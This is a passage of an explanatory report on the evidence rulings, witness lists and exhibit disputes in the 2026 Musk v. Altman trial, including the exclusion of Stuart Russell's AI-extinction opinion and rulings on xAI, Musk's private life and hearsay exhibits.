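# Pretrial motions, witness lists and exhibit disputes in Musk v. Altman (2026)

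## The lawsuit, the trial rules and the witness lists

Elon Musk filed *Musk v. Altman* in August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He accused OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and two of his co-founders there of turning a charity he had funded into a business. The defendants were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; many OpenAI companies; and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, and the jury gave its verdict on 18 May.

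In the weeks before the trial, the parties fought over which witnesses, subjects and documents the jurors would hear about. Gonzalez Rogers settled most of these disputes in two orders of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), dated 16 March, set the working rules of the trial, and *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March, dealt with the disputed evidence.

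### What Musk claimed

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Gonzalez Rogers set out what followed in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. Musk gave roughly $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent until September 2020. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* gives the total as $38,191,066, based on documents that came up at trial. In 2017 the founders concluded that they could not raise enough money from donors, and they quarreled over what to do. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the others leaned toward a for-profit affiliate. In September 2017 Musk told them to go off on their own or stay a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman assured him that they favored the nonprofit.

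Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and another $2 billion in 2021, then agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion more. In October 2025 OpenAI finished restructuring the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk wanted the court to undo that conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also wanted tens of billions of dollars.

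Both sets of defendants asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling that a claim has too little disputed evidence behind it to need a trial. On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused it to the OpenAI defendants, meaning Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI companies. Four claims against them survived:

- breach of charitable trust: they diverted assets that Musk had given for a charitable purpose;
- fraud: they made promises to Musk that they did not intend to keep;
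- constructive fraud: they breached a duty of trust toward Musk, who relied on them and lost by it;
- unjust enrichment: they kept a benefit that it would be unfair to keep.

Musk later dropped the two fraud claims. The only claim that survived against Microsoft was that it aided and abetted the OpenAI defendants' breach of their duties. The judge threw out an unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because Musk could not identify a benefit it had received directly from him. She also threw out a claim of interference with contract because Musk conceded that it failed along with a contract claim he had already abandoned. She had earlier moved the antitrust and competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims into a second phase.

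The January ruling matters for the evidence disputes because it set out what the jury had to decide, and therefore what evidence was relevant. On the charitable trust claim, the jury had to decide whether Musk gave on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source. On the fraud claim, it had to decide whether Altman and Brockman meant the assurances they gave in late 2017 and early 2018. Brockman wrote in his private notes in November 2017 that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) For Microsoft, the issue was actual knowledge. Musk had a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans.

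Another issue was whether Musk had sued in time. The statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, is three years for fraud in California, and the period starts when the victim discovers the fraud or should have. Musk sued in August 2024, so his fraud claim was too late if he knew or should have known before August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years. Musk said he discovered the alleged fraud in 2023. OpenAI pointed to his testimony that he suspected in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and to the terms sheet for the for-profit entity that Altman sent him in August 2018. The judge thought the evidence conflicted enough to leave the matter to a jury, which gave both sides reason to dispute any evidence of what Musk knew and when.

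### The rules of evidence and the calendar

A motion in limine is a request that the judge keep certain evidence from the jury. Lawyers usually make it before trial because jurors who have heard something damaging cannot easily disregard it, even if the judge tells them to.

Many of the motions rested on Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. Microsoft, for example, asked the judge to forbid questions about expert witness Jonathan Arnold's past litigation over family matters. She agreed in Order No. 2 because the litigation had no bearing on his expertise and could have turned jurors against him or misled them.

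Under Rule 702, experts may give opinions only if they are qualified and their opinions are relevant and reliable. A request to exclude an expert on these grounds is called a Daubert motion, after a 1993 Supreme Court case. Gonzalez Rogers found, for instance, that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist with nearly fifty years in the field, was qualified to tell jurors about the risks of AI, but she excluded one of his four opinions.

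Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. It is generally inadmissible unless an exception applies, because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. For example, a newspaper story saying that Altman misled his board would be hearsay if Musk's lawyers offered it to prove that he did. An email to Musk about the for-profit subsidiary would not be hearsay if OpenAI offered it only to show that Musk had notice of the plan, because the email's accuracy would not matter for that purpose. Arguments about notice were bound to arise because the limitations deadline was in dispute.

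Musk and OpenAI filed opposing motions in late February, with Musk filing late on Tuesday the 24th, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk, OpenAI seek to bar each other's evidence for fraud trial* (2026). The parties eventually filed ten motions in limine (five from Musk, two from OpenAI and three from Microsoft) and one Daubert motion, against Musk's damages expert. The witness lists were reported on 2 March. Gonzalez Rogers held a four-hour pretrial conference on 13 March, where she decided some questions from the bench and gave tentative views on many of the rest, according to Local News Matters. She issued Order No. 1 on 16 March and Order No. 2 on 25 March. Jury selection took place on 27 April, with evidence to start no earlier than the next day.

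### The working rules in Order No. 1

Gonzalez Rogers gave Musk 24 hours to present his case on liability, the OpenAI defendants 24 and Microsoft 8. Opening statements and closing arguments counted toward these limits. The defendants together had 32 hours, although Microsoft and OpenAI did not always have the same interests. Court sat from 8:30 to 1:40, Monday to Thursday, with two twenty-minute breaks. That left four and a half hours a day, so the 56 hours would fill between twelve and thirteen trial days.

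Court staff tracked each side's allotted time like a chess clock, and the judge was not flexible about adding more, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). She regarded managing that time as part of each side's strategy. She also banned sidebars, the private conferences at the bench that take up jurors' time, and "speaking objections", in which a lawyer uses an objection to argue a point to the jury. A lawyer could say "hearsay" and, if the judge asked for a reply, the opponent could say "not offered for the truth". Anything longer had to wait until the jurors left the room.

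The judge seated nine jurors and no alternates. The jurors could submit written questions, and they would decide whether Musk had sued in time and whether the defendants were liable. Their verdict was advisory, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine*, so the judge could adopt or reject their findings.

From the start, the judge barred any mention of settlement discussions, mediation or insurance. She also barred any mention of a party's wealth or lack of it unless the trial reached a punitive damages phase, which she did not expect. She gave no reasons for these standard bans. The usual reasons are that parties would stop making settlement offers if an opponent could read them out in court, and that jurors should not decide who is liable based on who can afford to pay.

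Both bans were tested to some extent. On 25 April, two days before jury selection, Musk messaged Brockman to see whether OpenAI wanted to settle, according to ABC7 News, and OpenAI described the exchange in a court filing on 3 May. When Brockman proposed that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The ban restricted only what the lawyers could put before the jury, so OpenAI could still describe the message in a filing that reporters would read.

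The wealth rule was an odd fit for a case that Gonzalez Rogers herself had called "billionaires versus billionaires", as The Ringer's *A Deep Dive Into the Elon Musk vs. Sam Altman Trial* (2026) recalled. It cannot have covered every question about money, because Big Technology reported that Musk's lawyer asked Brockman on the stand about a stake in OpenAI worth $30 billion. The most likely explanation is that the stake was relevant to Brockman's motive and to what he had gained from the alleged wrong, which were both at issue, unlike his overall wealth.

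The parties could call only the witnesses on the lists they had filed for the pretrial conference. To add a name, a party needed a court order and had to show good cause, which could include the need to rebut or impeach someone else's testimony. Impeaching a witness means attacking that witness's credibility, typically with an earlier statement that contradicts the testimony. Much the same rule applied to adding exhibits.

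Lawyers had to warn their witnesses about the judge's rulings, and a witness who ignored one risked having their entire testimony struck. For breaches of the order in general, she threatened penalties up to "terminating sanctions", which can end a party's case. She probably would not have struck all of Musk's testimony over one stray remark, but a lawyer preparing a talkative client would have had to take the possibility seriously.

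Under Order No. 2, if a party "opens the door" to any excluded evidence, the other side may ask the judge to reconsider the exclusion, out of the jury's hearing. For example, the judge granted Musk's request to exclude the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. If one of Musk's witnesses had told the jury that no public official ever looked at the restructuring, OpenAI could have asked the judge to admit those decisions. Lawyers could also use excluded evidence to impeach a witness, but only after discussing it with the judge.

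### The witness lists and the people who testified

The witness list made public on 2 March included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to MLex's *Musk, Nadella on witness list for upcoming US OpenAI trial* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *Musk, Altman, Nadella all on witness list for approaching US OpenAI trial* that Musk, Altman and Nadella were each listed for extended testimony.

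A listed witness might not appear in person. A party may play or read parts of a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial, and Order No. 1 required the parties to deliver the transcripts they meant to use by 17 April. The judge also reminded them to send subpoenas or get written confirmation for anyone they wanted to testify live. After the 13 March conference, Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) listed Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, as set to testify. It listed Nadella and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, only as "possible live witnesses". Nadella ultimately appeared in person, while the jury saw Murati on video.

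| Witness | Role | Expected before the trial | At the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Plaintiff | On the list, extended time | First witness; three days on the stand |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI president | On the list | On the stand from 4 May |
| Shivon Zilis | Former OpenAI board member, adviser to Musk | Set to testify | Testified 6 May |
| Mira Murati | Former OpenAI technology chief | Possible live witness | Video deposition, 6 May |
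| Satya Nadella | Microsoft chief executive | On the list, extended time; possible live witness | Testified 11 May |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI co-founder, former chief scientist | On the list | Testified 11 May |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI chief executive | On the list, extended time | Testified 12 May, about four hours |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Former OpenAI board members | Musk planned to use their depositions | Jury had heard both by 11 May |

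Musk testified the longest of the three chief executives. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, in Ars Technica, put his testimony at more than seven hours over the first two days, and the site's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* put it at three days in all. Much of that was cross-examination by William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer. The defense's focus on Musk makes sense because the conditions on the gifts, his reliance on the assurances and the date of his discovery all depended largely on his state of mind.

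Zilis mattered to both sides. She had advised Musk as a senior adviser while she had a role at OpenAI, and ABC7 News described her testimony about a six-week period in which the founders weighed different structures for raising money. Some of the assurances that Musk relied on had gone to her. Brockman emailed her that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, and Altman told her much the same. If she passed such messages to Musk, that helps him show reliance. But anything she told him about for-profit plans helps OpenAI argue that he missed the deadline to sue.

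Nadella was the witness on what Microsoft knew. According to notes of an October 2020 meeting, he said Microsoft needed to "think through" Musk's view of a closed OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers had cited the notes in January as a reason to let the aiding-and-abetting claim go to trial. On the stand he called the investment a "calculated risk", RTÉ reported. Piedmont Exedra (2026) observed that Microsoft had tried to avoid attention until then.

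Much of what the jury heard from Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley concerned the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati said in her deposition that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounted in *Under Threat of Perjury*. None of this bears directly on promises made to a donor in 2017, but Musk's lawyers used it to damage Altman as a witness when they cross-examined him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). How much weight it deserved is debatable. Misleading colleagues in 2023 is some evidence about Altman's honesty, but rather weak evidence about his intentions six years earlier, for which Brockman's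 notes were a better source.

### The dispute over the nonprofit experts

Both sides also planned to call professors. Musk's expert on how nonprofits customarily operate was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. OpenAI named three experts on related subjects, and Musk's fifth motion in limine asked the judge to make OpenAI choose one. Calling all three would be "needlessly cumulative, prejudicial to Musk, and a waste of the Court's time", his lawyers wrote, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman*. Evidence is cumulative when it repeats what the jury has already heard, and needless repetition is a ground for exclusion under Rule 403.

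OpenAI replied that its experts covered different subjects. Daniel Hemel of New York University's law school would explain how nonprofits ordinarily work with for-profit businesses, including through for-profit affiliates and intellectual property licenses. Peter Frumkin, who directs an institute on charity at Oxford and holds a chair at the University of Pennsylvania, would describe a broader trend of nonprofits adopting hybrid models to raise capital and keep talented staff. John Coates of Harvard Law School would rebut Schizer on governance and deal structure if needed. Hemel's and Frumkin's testimony still plainly overlapped, since both would in effect have told the jury that it is not unusual for a charity to have a commercial arm. OpenAI badly needed jurors to believe this because it had moved so much out of the nonprofit.

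Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion in a few lines. She wrote that the time limits were there to keep the trial efficient, and that "Neither party may dictate how the other uses their trial time." This is a good answer to the complaint about wasted time, since every hour that OpenAI spent on a third professor was an hour it could not spend cross-examining Musk. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about prejudice, since jurors may just count the experts on each side, and three professors against one looks like a consensus even if each speaks for only twenty minutes. Musk's lawyers could still point out the repetition on cross-examination or in closing.

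In its second motion, Microsoft asked the judge to stop Schizer from testifying about its conduct toward OpenAI. She granted the motion without having to resolve a dispute, because the subject was outside his expert report and Musk had conceded, in writing and at the conference, that he did not intend to ask about it. Expert reports let the other side prepare for an expert's opinions before hearing them in court. Schizer had testified by 11 May, but he could not tell jurors that an investor in Microsoft's position should have foreseen a breach of charitable duty. To prove what Microsoft knew, Musk had to rely on the company's emails and meeting notes and on the people who wrote them.

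## Disputes over prejudice: xAI, Musk's politics and private life, and AI extinction

Musk wanted to keep the jury from hearing about his AI company, xAI, and about his politics and private life. OpenAI wanted to keep out testimony that AI could wipe out humanity. Each side was concerned that these subjects might turn jurors against it for reasons that had little to do with the claims. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence as prejudicial only if the prejudice is unfair, so the parties argued mostly about how closely each subject was tied to something the jury had to decide.

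### xAI, Grok and the bid for OpenAI

Musk launched xAI in 2023, five years after he left OpenAI's board. Its chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. In his third motion in limine, Musk asked the judge to exclude all documents and testimony about the bid, Grok, and xAI's business and competitive practices, arguing that they were irrelevant and unduly prejudicial.

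There is a reasonable case for this request. Whether Altman and Brockman misled Musk in 2017 does not depend on what he did six years later, and a juror who disliked Grok might hold it against him. OpenAI, however, argued that Musk sued to undercut its growth and help xAI, his own competitor, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*.

Gonzalez Rogers mostly sided with OpenAI. In Order No. 2 she called Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant", particularly its corporate structure and the extent to which it competes with OpenAI, because his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". The structure mattered because Musk was complaining about OpenAI's turn to profit while running a for-profit AI company. She also declined to exclude the fourteen exhibits attached to the motion. Musk won only a limit on detail, as she would not let the case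 become a "mini-trial" about xAI and the nuances of its articles of incorporation. He could hardly have kept xAI out altogether, because his own damages expert used the size of his stake in it as an input.

As a competitor, Musk had a large financial incentive to sue that was unrelated to charity. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 at a reported value of about $250 billion, while OpenAI's most recent valuation was $852 billion, according to TIME (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI told the magazine that the remedies Musk wanted would have been "catastrophic" for OpenAI. This incentive is a reason to examine Musk's testimony carefully, but it is not evidence that OpenAI kept its promises, since people with selfish motives can have valid claims.

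Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, used the ruling extensively when he cross-examined Musk. He got Musk to confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI are all for-profit businesses and that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models, Piedmont Exedra reported. The second admission was awkward because Musk claimed he had given OpenAI money on the condition that it stay open source. According to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*, Musk also said that xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models and that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. CTV News described him as struggling to explain how his for-profit AI business differed from the one he was attacking.

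Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that Musk did not have to elaborate on xAI because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in a "quiet period", when securities rules restrict what a company may say. When Savitt asked why he had never started a nonprofit of his own, Musk replied, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it." Piedmont Exedra called this exchange his best moment on cross-examination.

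The bid caused Musk's lawyers more trouble. Order No. 2 mentioned it when describing the motion but did not rule on it separately. On 30 April, Savitt brought out that Musk and several for-profit investors had made the offer, which implied that Musk would have run OpenAI's assets as a business. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers then inadvertently opened the door to wide-ranging evidence about the bid by failing to object to a document.

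Grok's record played a smaller part than OpenAI might have hoped. Axios reported that by 30 April nobody had told the jury about the chatbot's racist posts, its nonconsensual images of adults or its explicit images of children. Savitt came closest when he suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist content. Musk answered that reading something racist or sexist does not make a person racist or sexist.

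After the jurors left one day, the lawyers discussed whether Musk's testimony had opened the door to questions about xAI's safety record. Gonzalez Rogers allowed only limited questions, because Musk had contrasted for-profit and nonprofit motives, according to the live coverage by Lopatto and Robertson (2026). She excluded both Grok's posts under the name "MechaHitler" and Altman's apology to a Canadian town after OpenAI failed to flag a mass shooter. Excluding both seems fair, because jurors who heard about one company's safety failures would have needed to hear about the other's, and neither company's failures had much to do with a donation made in 2017.

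### Musk's politics and private life

Musk's fourth motion covered his political activities, his possible use of ketamine, his attendance at the 2017 Burning Man festival in Nevada, and his relationship with Shivon Zilis. His filing called the material "inherently inflammatory" (Swift, 2026, *Musk seeks to keep 'inherently inflammatory' personal information out of OpenAI trial*). Gonzalez Rogers excluded the ketamine evidence and allowed the other three subjects for particular purposes.

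OpenAI's lawyers said that "a lot of significant communications" between Musk and the company took place while he was at Burning Man, according to Bloomberg Government. The founders were arguing about a for-profit structure around that time, so the judge found his attendance relevant to how much attention he had paid to the negotiations. The risk of prejudice under Rule 403 depends on who hears the evidence, and she did not think his attendance would shock anyone. At the 13 March hearing, she told Musk's East Coast lawyer that Burning Man is no big deal in the Bay Area, Local News Matters reported.

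**Ketamine.** OpenAI's theory here was similar, but it had much less evidence. Its lawyer William Frentzen said that Musk could not recall in his deposition whether he had taken the drug during key negotiations. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that a memory lapse caused by ketamine might be relevant. But the defendants could not point to other evidence that Musk had used it or to any evidence explaining its effects, and they had not connected the alleged use to specific decisions. Jurors would have had no way to test the insinuation in the lawyer's question.

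Musk's lawyer described his relationship with Shivon Zilis as "at times a romantic relationship". The judge found it "highly relevant" to Zilis's credibility and to her role as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI. Jurors had to decide whether to believe her about messages she had passed between the two sides. According to CCStartup, Musk reluctantly acknowledged at trial that Zilis is the mother of some of his children.

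The judge's ruling on Musk's politics was the most limited of the three that went against him. She ruled that his political activities were relevant only to the extent that he had tried to use political power to harm competitors such as OpenAI. She gave the example of Stargate, the data-center project that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. The reasoning resembles that of her xAI ruling. If Musk had used his position in government against a competitor, jurors could more easily believe that he was using the lawsuit the same way.

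She warned that too much questioning on any of these subjects could still become unduly prejudicial. This left a lot to her judgment during the trial, and the politics ruling was hard to apply. She had allowed evidence about politics only to show that Musk used political power against OpenAI. On 29 April Savitt reminded jurors that Donald Trump had employed Musk, a point CCStartup thought likely to appeal to people in a heavily Democratic area. The job helps show that Musk had political power, but not that he used it against OpenAI. The judge had already ruled that Musk could get a fair trial even from jurors who said they disliked him, since it would be impossible to find people in the Bay Area who had never heard of him.

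The judge gave Jonathan Arnold, Microsoft's expert witness, much more privacy than Musk. She barred questions about Arnold's family litigation as a collateral issue and, with the parties' agreement, let Microsoft seal parts of his deposition. She denied most of the requests to seal the filings on Musk's motion and let him redact only one sentence. Arnold's family litigation had no connection to OpenAI, whereas Zilis had carried messages between Musk and the company, and Musk had been negotiating with it around the time of the festival.

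### Stuart Russell's four opinions

OpenAI's first motion asked the judge to exclude Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk had hired to explain the risks of AI. Part of his testimony concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all tasks. He summarized his report in four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
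2. Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and systemic effects.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks.
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks of AI, they could become catastrophic.

In the motion, OpenAI called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" who had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. It dismissed his views as "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist".

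The Midas Project, a civil society group that has criticized OpenAI's restructuring, accused the company of contradicting itself. Altman and Russell had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2015 Altman had predicted that AI would most likely "sort of lead to the end of the world". The motion also argued that worries about an AI race at the expense of safety were irrelevant to the case, although OpenAI's own charter warns of such a race. The group had its own grievance against OpenAI, which had sent it a sweeping subpoena in the same lawsuit.

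The Decoder quoted no reply from OpenAI, but the company's argument in court is a partial answer. Its lawyers said that Russell's opinions lacked adequate scientific authority and were ultimately his personal views, though they did not dispute his credentials. A company can consistently believe that a danger is real and that an expert has no reliable way to measure it. This defense is weaker for the relevance argument. If OpenAI adopted a charter partly because it feared a race, the pressures behind such a race have some bearing on whether it kept to its mission.

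Gonzalez Rogers admitted the first three opinions. OpenAI had complained that Russell did not assess its own safety practices, but she thought his testimony could still help jurors decide whether the company had breached its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She saw no unfair prejudice, since Musk had "independently pursued his own for-profit AI company". She did not explain the connection, but she probably meant that if Russell's testimony made jurors afraid of AI companies, they would have reason to think badly of Musk too.

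OpenAI separately argued that the third opinion rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge relied on Russell's long experience, including his work on AI safety policy, and on his evidence of massive private investment in AI. She cited an appeals court decision that accepted forty years in an industry as a sufficient basis for expert testimony.

The judge rejected the fourth opinion because of the probabilities of human extinction it relied on. Russell had cited figures published by other people, and OpenAI objected that he had not analyzed them himself. Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own opinion. This answered the charge that he had invented a number, but left him with no analysis of his own to defend. The judge, quoting an earlier case, wrote that an expert cannot serve as "a conduit or transmitter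 for testimonial hearsay". She added that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

### The 1 to 3 percent estimate

At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer had attributed to Russell an estimate of a 1 to 3 percent risk of extinction each year for ten years. The lawyer said the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors afraid for themselves and their families, according to Local News Matters. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed.

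The record mostly supports Musk's lawyers. Besides their concession in Order No. 2, it includes Russell's deposition of 2 December 2025, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quoted at length. Russell attributed a 25 percent estimate to the economist Daron Acemoglu and said he did not know where Acemoglu got it, other than as a best guess. He put several AI researchers and chief executives "in this range". His own figure, the one he argued for, was the level of risk that humanity would accept as reasonable, which he placed closer to 1 in 100 million per year.

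The lawyer's numbers may have come from converting those estimates. A risk of 1 to 3 percent a year is roughly 10 to 26 percent over ten years, and the top of that range is close to Acemoglu's figure. If the numbers came from there, the lawyer presented other people's guesses as Russell's finding. The underlying objection would still hold, though, because Russell could not explain how anyone had arrived at those guesses.

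### The argument of 30 April

The judge granted OpenAI's motion to exclude all of Russell's fourth opinion, although her Rule 403 reasoning addressed only the probabilities, which did not appear in Russell's summary of the opinion. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, later prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event, and OpenAI objected. Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates and had left Russell free to mention the risk, Piedmont Exedra reported.

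Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and ruled on 30 April, before the jury came in, that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all. Molo said it was ironic for a company that claims to care about AI safety to keep the subject from jurors. "We all could die because of AI," he said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Ortutay reported that the judge answered that his client was "creating a company that is in the exact same space", and that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". She said a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, but this trial was not about that question.

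Her remark about xAI had no bearing on whether Russell's opinion was reliable. Her better argument was that the claims concerned a charitable trust, so jurors could decide whether Musk had given money on certain conditions without deciding how likely AI is to kill everyone. Molo's argument also had merit, since the seriousness of the danger helps explain why a donor would care so much about who controlled the technology. But other witnesses could also make that point.

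Musk himself had already told jurors that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone". He was explaining why he had wanted to start OpenAI, and for that purpose it did not matter whether his fear was scientifically sound. He also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. The jury therefore heard about extinction from an interested party, without an expert to support him.

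### Russell's testimony and OpenAI's answer

Russell, who was paid $5,000 an hour, testified on Monday 4 May. The dangers he listed included racial and gender discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. According to TechYes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026), the opposing lawyer objected that he was speculating when he turned to large-scale job losses. He also told jurors that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage over everyone else. Jurors did not hear his larger concerns about existential threats, according to AIChief.

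Russell's remaining testimony was of limited use to Musk. He described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", but, as eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out, he had not assessed OpenAI's internal safety policies, and his testimony did not show that the company had breached a specific founding commitment. The judge had admitted him despite that gap, but to persuade anyone, Musk's lawyers still had to connect his general account of the industry to particular decisions at OpenAI. Losing the fourth opinion probably made his testimony less dramatic without weakening their evidence much.

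OpenAI could challenge Musk's credibility on AI safety without arguing that AI was safe. Savitt did not dispute Musk's fears about AGI but suggested that they grew stronger whenever somebody else was in charge, Axios reported. He also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. Near the end of the trial, an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's credibility was also the judge's main reason for admitting evidence about xAI. In the second week, she told the lawyers that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

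## Exhibits: hearsay, outside investigations and unsealed messages

Much of the evidence about who was telling the truth was in old emails, texts and private notes. Under Order No. 1, such a document could reach the jury only if it was on the parties' filed exhibit list. A lawyer had to number it before showing it to any witness, using PX for Musk's exhibits and DX for the defendants'. Jurors could see it only after the judge had admitted it or both sides had stipulated (agreed) that it was admissible, unless she expressly allowed otherwise. The parties marked the agreed exhibits with an "S" on updated lists. The list was so long that the lawyers also prepared binders of documents for the witnesses.

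Lawyers had to make every exhibit public by 3 p.m. on the day it was admitted, eighty minutes after court normally adjourned. If a lawyer read out one line of an admitted email in the morning, reporters could read the rest of the exhibit that afternoon.

Many of the documents were public well before that. Excluding a document only keeps it from the nine jurors, and hiding it from the public takes a separate order to seal it. Lawyers attach disputed documents to their motions, so trying to exclude a document can make it public, as happened to Musk.

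### OpenAI's hearsay motion

OpenAI's second motion in limine concerned three of Musk's exhibits, two of them press articles. PX 324 was a Wall Street Journal article of 28 March 2025 about Altman's removal and return. A lawyer had questioned Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, about it at her deposition. PX 363 was an Economist article of 26 May 2024 about AI regulation, by McCauley and Helen Toner, another former director.

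Musk wanted to use the parts of the depositions in which McCauley and Toner discussed the two articles, but said he did not plan to put the articles themselves into evidence. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in Order No. 2 that precisely how he would use this testimony "remains elusive", and she went through the passages herself.

The judge excluded the testimony about the Journal article. Nobody on the witness list had written it, so OpenAI could not cross-examine its author. Musk could not get its sentences into evidence through "a backdoor" just because a lawyer had read them into a deposition. The ruling also covered McCauley's answers. An answer like "yes, that's right" means nothing without the quotation before it. McCauley had been a director and presumably knew some of the events first-hand, so lawyers who wanted her own account could have asked her what she saw.

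The judge allowed the Economist testimony because Toner was answering questions about her own words. A witness's own earlier writing can still be hearsay, but the rule exists mainly to let the other side question whoever made the statement, and Toner was there to be questioned. Gonzalez Rogers told the parties to apply the same approach to their other disputes.

The third exhibit, PX 362, was a series of social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. Musk said he was offering them for the statute of limitations dispute, to show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn sooner, and not as true statements. The judge pointed out that Musk had already told the court that he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture, and that he hired lawyers that year to investigate. The 2024 posts therefore cannot explain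 when he found out.

In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk commented publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", according to the January ruling published by FindLaw. The comment weakens an argument Musk could have made, that an outsider could hardly have known in 2021 if insiders kept quiet until 2024. The hearsay rule did not stop OpenAI from using the comment, because the rule does not cover a party's own statements when an opponent offers them. For the same reason, Musk's lawyers could use Brockman's private journal against him.

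### The attorneys general and the WilmerHale investigation

OpenAI also wanted jurors to hear about outside investigations of its conduct. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had investigated its restructuring around October 2025, and neither objected. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated Altman's November 2023 dismissal. In his first two motions in limine, Musk asked the judge to exclude both subjects.

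Musk argued that the attorneys general's decisions were hearsay, that they applied different legal standards, and that the evidence would intrude on the jury's fact-finding. Jurors could easily have taken a decision not to object to the conversion as approval of it. MLex's *Musk files motions in limine seeking to limit scope of California trial* (2026), for example, described the two officials as having "signed off on" the conversion.

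Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses say that the restructuring involved conversations and negotiations with the attorneys general. They could not mention the outcome, any report or the specifics of the talks. She excluded all four exhibits attached to the motion:

- two press releases, which were hearsay with no exception;
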